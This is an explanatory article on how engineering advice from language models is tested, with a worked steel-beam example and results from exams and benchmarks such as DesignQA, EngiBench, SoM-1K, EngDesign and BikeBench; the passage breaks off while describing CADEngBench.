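# Testing AI Engineering Advice: Accuracy, Constraints and Designs That Fail

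## What sound engineering advice requires

Engineers now use language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, to draft calculations and propose designs, for example to size a beam, tune a controller or set the wall thickness of a tank. People who test this advice draw on two older practices. Computer scientists measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Engineers check a design against stated limits on paper, then in simulation, then on a built object. A client needs to know whether the numbers are correct, whether the design respects every limit, and whether the reply makes clear when no design can respect them all. A reply can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

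### Constraints, margins and safety factors

*Engineering Design Optimization* (Martins and Ning, 2022) describes design as a loop. An engineer starts from an initial design, analyses how it would perform, decides whether the performance is good enough, and changes the design if it is not. The analysis may involve a numerical model or building and testing the design. A language model can take over any part of this loop, from proposing the first design to judging that the final one is good enough.

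In mathematical form, the letter x stands for everything the designer may choose. For a wing, x might hold the span and the width; for a beam, only the choice of steel section. A constraint is a limit that the design must respect, such as a maximum stress, deflection, cost or temperature. By convention each constraint becomes a function that must not rise above zero, and the design problem reads:

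choose x so that gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint i

There is usually also a quantity to minimise, such as mass, but it only ranks designs that already meet the constraints. A feasible design satisfies every constraint at once, so a design that meets nine limits out of ten is infeasible. Each added constraint shrinks the set of feasible designs or leaves it unchanged, and enough constraints can leave it empty. The useful reply is then that no feasible design exists, preferably with the limit that would have to be relaxed.

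Margin is the distance from a limit as a fraction of that limit. If a stress must stay below a maximum, the constraint can take the form g = stress / maximum − 1, and the value of g is the margin. A value of −0.35 means the stress is 35% below the limit, which is safe, and +0.21 means it is 21% above the limit, which is unsafe. For a minimum, such as the lowest acceptable stiffness, the safe side is above the limit, so a margin is ambiguous unless the reader knows which side is safe.

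A safety factor asks for spare capacity in advance. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines it as a multiplier on the limit load, which is the largest load that engineers expect the structure to meet in its service life. The standard then computes a "margin of safety":

allowable load / (limit load × safety factor) − 1

A part passes if the result is zero or higher. This result differs from the margin defined above because it compares the allowable load with the factored load instead of the unfactored limit load, so the two give different percentages for the same part.

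The best-known safety factor, the 1.5 that US regulations require for aircraft, came from experience rather than theory. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace it to US Air Corps requirements of 1930 and 1934, and to the observation that aeroplanes with roughly that reserve were flying safely. They write that the reserve covers parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance, loads above the expected maximum, and the extra deflection those loads cause. In 1966, for example, turbulence over Gotemba in Japan put a gust load far above the design limit on a Boeing 707, BOAC Flight 911, and the aircraft broke up.

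Zipay and colleagues stress that the safety factor does not cover faulty calculations, faulty computer models or poor design practice. So nobody can excuse a language model's mistake by saying the safety factor will absorb it. A calculation that understates the load by a fifth uses up part of the reserve that engineers set aside for a storm.

### One beam in numbers

The IPE 220 is a standard European I-shaped steel section, 220 mm deep. British Steel's *European sections IPE sections* (2026) lists the three properties that matter here. Its second moment of area, I, is 2,772 cm⁴ and governs how far the beam sags. Its elastic modulus, 252 cm³, is used to calculate the highest stress that a bending moment causes in the section while the steel still springs back. Its plastic modulus, 285 cm³, is used to calculate the largest bending moment the section can carry, which it reaches when all of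 the steel across it has yielded.

In this example, the beam spans 6 m and rests on a support at each end, where it is free to rotate ("simply supported"). A floor slab stops it from twisting sideways ("laterally restrained"). The steel begins to deform permanently ("yields") at 275 MPa, and its stiffness E is 210 GPa. The load w is 10 kN per metre, roughly the weight of a tonne on each metre. We ignore the beam's own weight, which would add less than 3% to the load.

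The bending moment peaks at mid-span, at wL²/8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kN·m. Dividing this by the elastic section modulus gives a stress of about 179 MPa, 35% below the yield limit of 275 MPa. With a safety factor of 1.5 against yield, NASA's formula gives a margin of 275 / (179 × 1.5) − 1, or about +0.03, so the beam passes narrowly.

The sag at mid-span is 5wL⁴/(384EI), which comes to 29 mm. A common limit is span/250, here 24 mm. The beam exceeds this limit by 21%, so the design is infeasible even though the beam is far from breaking. NASA counts "excessive deformation" as a failure, along with rupture and collapse.

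The figure of 250 is a convention, not a result of physics. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a design guide, lists span/250 among the French limits, for cases where sag could affect a building's appearance. For French floors in general, the limit on total sag is span/200, which is 30 mm here, and the same beam would just meet it. Germany sets no national figure, so the engineer takes one from the manufacturer's instructions or agrees one with the client. According to the guide, the Eurocodes, Europe's common structural standards, also recommend that each project set its own limits. An adviser who does not know which limit applies cannot tell whether the IPE 220 is feasible, even if the calculations are correct.

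With the 24 mm limit, the next section up, an IPE 240, passes both checks. Under the same load it sags about 21 mm at a stress of 139 MPa. But it weighs 30.7 kg per metre, compared with 26.2 for the IPE 220. If the client has capped the weight at 28 kg per metre, the IPE 220 is the heaviest section allowed on British Steel's list, and it sags too far. No section on the list then meets all the limits, though each limit looks reasonable alone.

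Under a heavy enough load the beam will collapse, whatever the client agrees to. At 15.4 kN/m the outermost steel at mid-span starts to yield. As the load increases, yielding spreads inward until the whole cross-section has yielded and the beam turns there like a hinge. Seoul National University's lecture slides *Ultimate loads on beams* find the load at which this happens by equating the work done by the load with the work absorbed by the hinge. If each half of the beam rotates by a small angle θ, the hinge absorbs 2Mₚθ, where Mₚ is the largest moment the section can carry. A load w per unit length on a span L does work of wL²θ/4 as it descends, so the collapse load is 8Mₚ/L². For the IPE 220, Mₚ is 285 cm³ × 275 MPa = 78.4 kN·m, and the collapse load is about 17.4 kN/m.

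| Load (kN/m) | Moment at mid-span (kN·m) | Highest stress (MPa) | Sag (mm) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 37 | 148 | 24 | Exactly at the span/250 limit |
| 10 | 45 | 179 | 29 | Strong enough, but sags too far |
| 15.4 | 69 | 275 | 45 | Steel begins to yield |
| 17.4 | 78 | 275 throughout the section | No fixed value | Collapse |
| 20 | 90 needed, 78 available | None | None | No equilibrium exists |

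To stay at rest under a load of 20 kN/m, the beam would need to resist a moment of 90 kN·m at mid-span, but its section can resist at most 78.4 kN·m. The beam would collapse, so a question about its sag at rest under that load has no answer. The load is 15% above the collapse load. Because testers can compute this limit so exactly, they can write requests that exceed it by a known amount.

### Four failures that fluent text hides

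A language model takes some text, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, and further training favours replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. Current models can work through a long calculation before they reply, and many can pass the arithmetic to other software. But no step in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the beam it describes, so a model can write orderly engineering prose whether or not a sound check has been done.

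One possible failure is a wrong number. The formula for a beam with rigidly fixed ends is the one above without the factor of 5, so using it by mistake gives a sag of 5.8 mm instead of 29 mm. "The deflection is 5.8 mm, well within the 24 mm limit" reads as smoothly as the correct answer, with units, a comparison and a conclusion. In hand calculations, a colleague might have suspected the error from a crossed-out line or a hesitant note, but generated text has no such marks.

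A recommended design can break a constraint even when every number in the reply is right. Suppose the AI computes a stress of 179 MPa, compares it with the 275 MPa limit, notes a comfortable reserve and recommends the IPE 220. Its statements about stress are all true, but the design is infeasible because the beam deflects too much, which the AI never checked. Readers find an omission like this harder to spot than an error because no sentence is false, and the correct working on stress makes the missing deflection check less noticeable.

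When a request is impossible, the danger is that the model accepts it. The elastic formulas still produce values long after they stop applying. For a load of 20 kN/m, they give a stress of 357 MPa and a sag of 58 mm, although the beam would already have collapsed. Yang and Wang (2026) write in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It* that "a calculation can be arithmetically careful and still be the wrong thing" to give an engineer, and they name a load past collapse as one such case. They call a problem flawed when a changed value or assumption leaves no physical state that could satisfy it.

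A reply's status is a label, "solved" or "cannot solve", that determines what the rest of a workflow does with the reply. Other software may read this label without looking at the prose. A rejection is a reply that marks the problem as unsolvable or flawed, or withholds a required answer. If the problem was solvable, the rejection is a false alarm. Rejections and false alarms both matter, because a model that rejected everything would never accept an impossible load but would be useless.

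A reply with misplaced confidence invites the wrong amount of trust. In the beam example, an expert would be nearly certain of the 45 kN·m moment, fairly sure of the 29 mm deflection, and quite unsure whether the limit is span/250 or span/200 until the client confirms it. Generated text tends to present a guessed limit as confidently as a computed moment. An explicit figure such as "95% confident" helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies.

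A test that catches one of these failures may miss the others. Comparing a reply with a known answer exposes the 5.8 mm mistake, but finding a forgotten deflection check that nobody asked about requires checking every constraint. A tester can find out whether a model will accept an impossible problem only by deliberately posing one. Confidence is hard to judge from a single reply, because a model that is 90% sure should still be wrong one time in ten.

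### Benchmarks, simulators and verifiers

The simplest benchmark compares each reply with a reference answer. This works for "What is the mid-span deflection?", where 29 mm is right and 5.8 mm is wrong, but not for "Choose a beam", because many sections, including the IPE 240 and IPE 270, meet the stress and deflection limits.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heated, stirred tank. Infinitely many controller designs would keep the tank's temperature within the required limits, so there is no single "golden design" to match. The paper's benchmark extracts the design values from a model's reply and runs them through engineering software. It returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log of what happened. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a design meets all requirements.

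Such a benchmark uses two kinds of software. A simulator computes how a proposed design would behave under a physical model. A verifier is any program outside the language model that checks a design and returns pass, fail or a score. For the beam, the simulator could be three lines of code that compute 179 MPa and 29 mm, and the verifier one more line that compares 29 with 24 and returns "fail". The verifier is useful because persuasive wording does not affect its comparison.

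A verifier checks only the constraints that somebody wrote into it. *Engineering Design Optimization* gives the example of an optimiser, a program that searches automatically for the best design, set to reduce a car's drag. Without an explicit constraint on interior volume or strength, it might flatten the car to zero height. A human designer would leave room for passengers without being told. A language model that revises its design until the verifier returns "pass" is in much the same position as the optimiser, and a missing constraint may go unnoticed in both cases.

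A benchmark's construction also limits what it can measure. Guo and colleagues supply a reference design for every task, which proves that the task is feasible. This is a sensible safeguard against unfair questions, but it means the pass rate doesn't measure how a model handles a request that has no solution.

### Solving the equations and describing reality

Engineers verify a simulator by checking whether the computer solved its equations correctly, and validate it by checking whether those equations describe the real object well enough for the purpose at hand. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), assigns verification to mathematics and validation to physics. The terms can be confusing because a "verifier" in the sense above may check a design against a simulator that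 nobody has validated.

Verification has two parts. Developers check the code, most often by comparing its output with exact solutions to known problems. Users then check their own calculation. A typical structural program divides an object into a mesh of small pieces, and the user repeats the run with smaller pieces to see whether the result settles. For the beam, the result from a verified program should settle at 29.0 mm, the value the equation gives.

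A real beam might sag by a different amount. Its bolted end connections resist rotation a little, and the steel delivered to the site may be stronger than its nominal 275 MPa. NAFEMS and ASME give the opposite example of a perfectly "clamped" beam end, which is easy to specify mathematically but which no laboratory can build. Only measurement shows how much such differences matter. In the University of Cambridge's laboratory exercise *Plastic Collapse*, engineering students load simply supported beams of different lengths until they collapse, recording the deflection as they go. This is a small-scale validation of the same plastic-hinge theory that yields the 17.4 kN/m.

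*Engineering Design Optimization* warns against confusing precision (the model is solved correctly) with accuracy (the model agrees with the physical system). If a language model quotes a floor deflection of 28.99 mm, the figure is precise, but its last two digits carry no information about a real floor.

Validation also covers only a limited range of conditions. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides, describes a validation domain, which is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared the model with measurements. A traffic model meant for rush hour needs to be validated with rush-hour data. Outside the tested range, the simulator extrapolates. Measurements on lightly loaded beams support its predictions for other lightly loaded beams, but provide much weaker support for predictions near collapse, where the steel behaves differently. This matters when a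 language model proposes unusual designs, because they are more likely to fall outside the tested range.

NAFEMS and ASME recommend that modellers finish their predictions before they see the experimental results, because people who know the measured value tend to adjust the model until it fits. A match reached this way shows that the model can reproduce that experiment, but gives less reason to trust its predictions for the next one.

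### The ladder of evidence

Evidence for a piece of engineering advice can come from four sources, and the more of the real world a source takes into account, the longer it takes to produce evidence. The quickest and least realistic source is an answer key. Grading takes moments, so testers can pose thousands of questions, but only ones whose answers are already known.

Testers can use simulation to evaluate new designs under many loads, within the limits of the physical model and the constraints they wrote down. If they forget a constraint or make a wrong assumption about the supports, the error affects every design in the test in the same way, so simulating more designs does not expose it.

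A prototype test includes the effects of real materials, joints and workmanship. NASA requires prototype hardware to be built with the same drawings, materials, tooling and processes as the flight hardware. It also requires test loads high enough to show that the design will survive its ultimate load. But a prototype test usually covers only a few specimens, for a short time, under loads that the test engineers thought of.

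The highest level of evidence is years of service. Some damage takes time to develop, such as fatigue, which accumulates as loads come and go, and creep, the slow permanent deformation of a part under lasting load and heat. Other failures happen only in a rare event, such as a gust stronger than the design assumed. Engineers can speed up some of this in the laboratory, but a record of long use is the most direct evidence that they anticipated the right conditions. It is also the scarcest evidence for advice from language models. Developers replace their models within months, while a floor beam should last for decades, so a model will usually be out of use long before anyone has a service record for the designs it proposed.

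## Exam questions and answer keys, 2023 to 2025

The earliest tests of language models as engineers used exams written for people. These exams come with questions, an answer key and a standard that employers already understand. To become licensed in the United States, engineers take two exams. The Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam has 110 questions and is meant for students close to graduation. The Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam has 80 questions and is for engineers with at least four years of work experience.

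### Licensing exams in 2023

*Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE)* (Naser, Ross and colleagues, 2023) tested two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, on practice exams from the council that runs the FE and PE exams. The researchers typed in the questions one at a time and marked each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. ChatGPT-4 scored 70.9% on 79 FE questions and 46.2% on 39 PE questions in structural engineering. Bard scored 39.2% and 41%. The council does not publish a pass mark, but engineers have long put it at 60 to 70% for the FE exam. ChatGPT-4 might therefore have passed the FE exam, but probably not the PE exam. Much of the method's appeal is its speed, since the whole exercise took about two hours.

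The percentage gap between the two chatbots on the PE exam amounts to two answers out of 39. Naser and colleagues left out many questions whose drawings they could not turn into text. In the FE set, both chatbots answered every ethics question correctly and every structural design question incorrectly. A candidate with that record might pass the exam but should not be trusted to size a beam.

One PE-style question concerned a beam 20 feet long, 4 inches wide and 12 inches deep, with a spread load and a weight at mid-span. ChatGPT-4 calculated the bending moment correctly but did not divide by 12 when calculating the second moment of area. It therefore reported a stress of 156.25 psi instead of 1,875 psi, a twelvefold error that no ordinary safety factor would cover.

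Marking only the final answer can also miss errors in the working. In a sample solution that Naser and colleagues describe as "clear and concise", ChatGPT-4 adds three forces and gets a horizontal total of −0.67 N instead of +0.30 N. Because the vertical forces are much larger, its final answer of 6.17 N is only 2% above the correct 6.05 N. Candidates choose the value that is "most nearly" right, so one who made the same error would probably still get the mark.

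*Performance of ChatGPT on the US Fundamentals of Engineering Exam* (Pursnani, Sermet and Demir, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 134 practice questions for the environmental engineering version of the exam. Faculty at the University of Iowa had compiled the questions, nearly all multiple choice, but had not published them. A second language model compared the answers with the key, and people then checked its grading. GPT-4 scored 66.42%. When the researchers added an instruction to explain each answer and choose the most suitable option, it scored 75.37%, a gain of twelve questions. In the sections that relied most on mathematics, the score rose from 65.51% to 86.21%, though these had only 29 questions.

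The engineering content was the same in both runs. Part of the gain came from exam technique. With the instruction, GPT-4 stopped giving answers that were not among the options, and worked towards one of them or made an educated guess. The FE exam deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so a guess can only help, but an engineer who needs a wall thickness would be better off if the model admitted doubt. Pursnani and colleagues also varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, scored between 47% and 59% with no steady trend, so much of that spread may be luck.

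### Finding the rule that applies

Exam questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them, but a working engineer often has to find the relevant limit in a long document first. *DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill using the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which student teams design, build and race a car, along with drawings and test data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team.

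DesignQA has 1,451 questions in six groups. The yes/no questions are scored by the share of correct answers. The other groups use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fraction of the reply that belongs in the correct answer with the fraction of the correct answer that appears in the reply. A model that lists three of the ten relevant rules and nothing else scores 1 on the first fraction and 0.3 on the second, for an F1 score of 0.46.

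The best model in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o with the whole rulebook in its prompt. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the set with several ways of finding the relevant pages. The table's last column shows the best *MCERF* result for each task.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4o with whole rulebook | GPT-4o with simple search | GPT-5-mini, best method per task |
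|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule by its number | 1,192 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| List every rule on a topic | 30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Name a highlighted part | 31 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Say whether a part is visible | 62 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Check a drawing against a size rule | 120 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Check performance data against a rule | 16 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

These scores measure a whole system, not just the language model. GPT-4o's score for quoting rules fell from 0.89 to 0.19 when a simple search program chose which passages it could read, because the right passage was often missing. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues replaced that program with one that matches pages as images, which keeps their headings and layout, and GPT-4o scored 0.61.

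The score for checking drawings also needs a higher baseline than the 0.5 from random guessing. For each of 20 size rules, Doris and colleagues made two drawings that comply and one that does not. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore score 0.67, about the same as GPT-4o with simple search.

Listing every rule on a topic remains the weakest task, and it matters most for feasibility, since a designer who misses a rule may break it without noticing. The grading is somewhat harsh because the key includes rules that other relevant rules refer to, which are outside the scope of the question. But GPT-4o also left out rules that contained the search word itself. Its one mistake on performance data was also an omission. Given a chart of the driver sizes that the car must accommodate, it approved the design after finding that the heights complied, but it never compared the weights,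 which broke the rule.

### Changing the question

A single score cannot show why a model fails. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, tried to separate the causes by rewriting each problem. Their set covers about 1,760 problems at three levels of difficulty. (An unrelated framework for optimising designs, by Felten and colleagues, has the same name, so a score "on EngiBench" may refer to either.)

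Level 1 questions need one formula, for example to calculate the energy a drone uses in half an hour at 200 watts. Level 2 questions need several steps. In one example, a drone with an 8,000 mAh, 11.1-volt battery flies 6 km at 30 km/h. It normally draws 180 watts, but the first half of the trip is uphill and takes 20% more power. The trip lasts 12 minutes and uses about 40 watt-hours, and the battery holds about 89, so the drone can make the trip. Level 3 has 43 open-ended tasks from modelling competitions, similar to designing a delivery drone system that balances range, payload and cost.

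Each problem in the first two levels has one correct answer and three rewritten versions. One version changes the numbers and the setting, another supplies the formulas and constants, and the third removes the engineering and leaves only the mathematics. The best models, including GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 80% on Level 2. Gemini's score fell by only 1.2% when the numbers and setting changed. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, fell by 11.4%, then rose by 16.6% when it had the formulas and by a further 15.5% when only the mathematics remained. Much of its difficulty was therefore in turning a description into equations. In the beam example, the equivalent step is recognising that the ends are free to rotate, which makes the sag 29 mm rather than 5.8 mm.

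Level 3 has no answer key in the strict sense. Language models graded the replies against the competitions' own marking criteria, and people reviewed the scores. The best models came close to 7.0, compared with 8.74 for human experts, a demanding comparison because the human work came from prize-winning entries and top students. The models were better at extracting information from the task than at applying specialist knowledge and allowing for uncertainty. Meta's Llama 4 did well on the structured levels, but in one open-ended task it scored zero for weighing competing aims because it discussed no trade-offs.

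### Marking the working

Faulty working can produce a right answer, as in the example of the three forces, so later testers also began to grade the steps. For *SoM-1K*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,065 strength-of-materials problems from textbooks and competitions, more than half of them about beams. Each model answered every problem five times, and a program selected the majority answer. Experts then gave that answer credit only if both the reasoning and the result were correct.

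Alibaba's Qwen-plus had the best score, 56.6%. Like the other text-only models, it worked from a written description of each diagram that people had checked. Models that could read images generally did better with the description than with the diagram alone. Among 100 problems that every model failed, misreading the problem caused 34% of failures by Qwen-VL, an image-reading model, when it had the diagram and 6% when it had the description. The descriptions contain no solution steps, but someone has to identify the supports and loads correctly to write one, so Qwen-plus scored 56.6% with part of the engineer's job already done by a person.

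Most often, the errors in those 100 problems were in engineering knowledge, but the models sometimes got the arithmetic wrong too. One model wrote the correct formula for a minimum diameter and then reported 2.1 cm instead of 5.5 cm. Strength in that formula rises with the cube of the diameter, so the part would have had about one eighteenth the strength it needed.

Expert marking is slow. Wan and colleagues had to grade almost 15,000 selected answers across all combinations of model and prompt. They had first tried an automatic grader on 200 problems, but it agreed with the experts only 83% of the time.

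Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 problem templates for *EngChain*, covering chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes the question and produces a worked solution. They generated 15 versions from each template, for a total of 1,350 problems. A final answer counts as correct if it is within 1% of the key. A step counts as correct if its meaning is close enough to that of a step in the worked solution and its number is within 2%.

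GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini shared the top score for final answers, 63.11%, while the top score for steps, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, was only 19.32%. The step score mostly measures how closely a model's work resembles one particular solution, so this gap is weak evidence for Gull and colleagues' claim that models are often "right for the wrong reasons". In a follow-up, they asked GPT-4o to review 4,118 steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro that had failed to match the worked solution, and it judged 74% of them to be valid alternatives. For example, an engineer can find a beam's stress from its elastic section modulus or from its second moment of area and depth. Both methods are sound, but their intermediate numbers differ.

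Of the 1,072 steps that GPT-4o judged to be real errors, 59% were conceptual, such as a wrong formula or a misapplied principle, and 14% were calculation mistakes. No human had yet checked these judgments, and the 83% agreement in SoM-1K is a reason to treat them cautiously. The final answers are firmer evidence about difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% of intermediate problems right but only 45.2% of advanced ones, which often require several calculations that depend on each other.

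### Leaked questions

A model's training text may include the questions later used to test it. The model may then recall an answer without being able to work it out. Pursnani and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had seen one ethics question before, because it always chose the right option when it gave no explanation but the wrong one when it had to explain its reasoning. Their question set was unpublished, but much of it came from exam preparation books, and students may have posted some of the questions online.

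Each run of an EngChain template can use new numbers to produce a problem that has never appeared before. This makes recall less useful, although a model may still have learned the standard method from a textbook. Zhou and colleagues took many of their structured problems from public benchmarks, so their altered versions serve partly to check whether a model saw the originals in training. A lower score on an altered version does not prove that it did, because the rewriting may also make a problem harder or less clear. Gemini's 1.2% drop suggests that recalling exact questions contributed little to its result.

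### Wrong answer keys

The answer key may be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects, including engineering. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all of them with subject experts, using language models as a cross-check. The audit confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections don't affect scores because they concern only the explanation that accompanies the answer.

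The corrections raised models' scores by roughly 7 to 11 percentage points overall. On text questions where the problem or the answer had changed, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Part of this rise may come from how the questions were selected, because disagreement between models and the key helped the auditors find suspect questions. But some errors were clear, such as a chemistry question with incorrect molecular masses, which left its equations with no solution. The grader would have marked a model wrong for correctly calling that question impossible.

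Engineering was among the hardest subjects to audit. The auditors judged the problem statement valid for only about a quarter of the engineering questions they could not confirm at first, and left most of the rest uncertain. They made corrections only in subjects where experts could settle the answer reliably, which excluded engineering. Engineering answers often depend on an unstated convention, such as the choice between span/250 and span/200 for a floor beam, and an answer that uses one convention will be marked wrong if the key uses the other.

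These doubts matter more as scores rise. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 28% of HLE's questions, so once a model scores above 72%, every question it misses could be one of those.

### Scores in 2026

The scores above for EngiBench, SoM-1K and EngChain come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The DesignQA results are from 2026, but they come from a small model that is well behind today's best. On a standard set of mechanics problems, four models from 2026 answered every question correctly. That set can no longer rank these models, though it can still identify a new model that does worse.

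Harder questions of the same kind would make it possible to rank models again, but each would still need a fixed answer. That excludes most design work, where many solutions are acceptable, which is why Guo and colleagues built their benchmark, EngDesign, around simulators. It also excludes requests that nobody can meet. EngChain's templates check that the calculated stress in a part stays below the material's yield point. This keeps the questions realistic, but it also means that a model could score 100% without ever being tested on a load that the part cannot carry.

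## Running proposed designs in simulators, 2025 to 2026

Open-ended design problems have no single correct answer, so testers list the requirements every acceptable design must meet and use a simulator to check each proposal against them.

Most of the difficulty is then in writing the requirements. The floor beam needed only two, one on stress and one on sag, but one research group needed 40 for a bicycle. For a mechanical alarm clock, the tester first has to find out how that clock works, because it may run on a falling weight or a spring.

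### How EngDesign tests a design

EngDesign, a simulator-based benchmark by Guo and colleagues, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robots, operating systems and analog chips. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers dropped 85 for faults such as unclear wording or a goal that no design could reach.

Each test begins with a written brief, about a page long on average, that states the goals and limits. The model must reply in a fixed format, giving its reasoning first and then filling in a form with named fields that a program can read without interpreting prose. In one control task, the form has fields for two numbers, theta and tau, and for the coefficients of the two polynomials that define the controller.

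A script written for the task copies the values from the form into engineering software. For a controller, this may be MATLAB, which can calculate how quickly the system reaches a new target, how far it overshoots, how long it takes to settle and how close it comes to instability. For a circuit, it may be the simulator SPICE. For a structure, it may be a finite-element program, which calculates stresses on a mesh.

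Finally, the script compares the results with the requirements and awards up to 100 points. The tasks have 473 graded items in total, or between four and five per task on average. A stable controller that misses some of its performance targets might earn 20 points. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, so one with 90 points still fails.

### Results for the models of 2025

Guo and colleagues tested twelve models and settings, with three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, at 34.4%, and GPT-4o's was 15.7%. The table compares o3 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an overall pass rate of 29.5%.

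| Field | Tasks | o3 pass rate (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 63 | 57 |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41 | 13 |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Control | 18 | 35 | 33 |
| Structures | 13 | 31 | 50 |
| Operating systems | 8 | 25 | 10 |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 24 | 0 |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 21 | 44 |
| Analog chips | 5 | 0 | 0 |

No model passed any of the analog chip tasks, but there were only five. The two models also differ so much from field to field that the overall pass rate is a poor guide to how useful either is for a particular job. For example, someone sizing a structure in 2025 would have done better with the model that had the lower overall pass rate.

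Repeated attempts at the same task gave different results. Of the tasks each model passed at least once, o3 passed 61% on all three attempts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and faster model, passed 20%. A user who gets a feasible design may therefore get an infeasible one by asking the same question again.

In a second experiment on 71 of the tasks, four models could revise their designs. After each attempt, the model received its previous design with the score, the measured performance and the log. After ten rounds, o3 passed nearly 60%, but every model still failed the analog chip tasks.

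The 60% is a fair estimate of what an engineer could get by connecting o3 to a good simulator, and the 34% of what they would get without one. But the same script produced both the feedback and the final result. A design revised ten times against one set of checks may fit those checks closely but have little margin under other conditions. An engineer would want to see it pass a load case not used in the revisions.

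Guo and colleagues also labelled the failed designs of three models by hand, giving a design more than one label if it had several faults. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints each made up 31.9% of the labels. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, missing knowledge made up 30.7% and broken constraints 36.0%. Textbook solutions applied where they did not fit were less common (15.9% for Gemini and 10.5% for Claude), as were invented equations or parameters (12.4% and 13.2%). Arithmetic errors made up only 6.2% and 7.0%.

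Models also made more errors of knowledge than of arithmetic in the earlier exam-style tests. Breaking constraints is a new kind of error, and it is harder to excuse than the forgotten deflection check in the beam example because the brief stated the limits.

All of these results come from models available by spring 2025. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on seven EngDesign problems, which formed one task in a larger benchmark. It reports only how the models ranked on that task, so it is unclear how many of the seven designs met their requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Seed 2.0 Pro tied for first, and Claude Opus 4.6 came last.

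### Forty constraints on a bicycle

*BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) describes each bicycle with 64 numbers and settings and checks it against 40 constraints. Thirty-one are geometric formulas that catch faults such as tubes that do not meet or parts with a negative length. Another uses a trained program to check for subtler faults in the frame. Two require the stress in the frame to stay below the yield point under two kinds of load, and six concern the angles of the rider's knees, hips and shoulders. Ten further measures, including weight, air drag and resemblance to a requested style, rank the bicycles that pass.

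Even the human designs in the researchers' collection broke 2.7 constraints each on average. About 95% failed one of the two strength checks. The drawing software does not show tube thickness prominently, and many designers never changed it. The bicycles looked right on screen, and a reviewer could not have told from the picture that anything was wrong.

The only language model in the test was OpenAI's GPT-5, in October 2025. It received 25 valid and 25 invalid bicycle designs with their scores, then wrote 100 new ones for each of 100 combinations of rider, purpose and style. Its designs broke an average of 0.45 constraints each, so at least 55% were feasible, since every infeasible design breaks at least one. The average rose to 1.29 in a second setting, where the rules hide the test riders until a method has finished its trial evaluations.

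Several other methods broke no constraints in the first setting. They combined a smaller generative model with an optimiser and could evaluate up to a million trial designs, whereas GPT-5 had 50 examples to learn from. The comparison is evidence for using an optimiser where a fast evaluator exists, but it is weaker evidence of how much GPT-5 knows about bicycles.

BikeBench is fast partly because it uses trained predictors instead of running a full simulation for each bicycle. Regenwetter and colleagues trained one predictor on nearly 15,000 structural simulations and another on 4,000 simulations of air flow around a cyclist. A "pass" on strength is therefore a prediction that the frame would be strong enough in a structural simulation. The simulation and the prediction can each add error, especially for unusual frames.

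### Changing the dimensions afterwards

Engineers rarely use a design exactly as they receive it. If a client asks for a wider bracket, someone changes one dimension, and the rest of the shape should adjust. If the bolt holes stay where they were, one may be too close to an edge. A computer model that adjusts correctly is called parametric.

Singh and Dubey, in *CADEngBench*, test for this with 40 mechanical parts, which a language model must describe in CadQuery, a programming library for computer-aided design (CAD). They check each part at four levels:

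- **L0:** the code runs and produces a valid solid.
- **L1:** the shape matches the request.
- **L2:** the part survives changes to its dimensions and satisfies its logical constraints.
- **L3:** the part passes physical checks based on formulas, like the stress and sag formulas for the beam.

For the logical part of L2, Singh and Dubey use Z3, a solver that takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. If someone has written the conditions in a form it accepts, a solver can cover a whole range of values at once, including bad combinations that a test with a few altered dimensions can miss.

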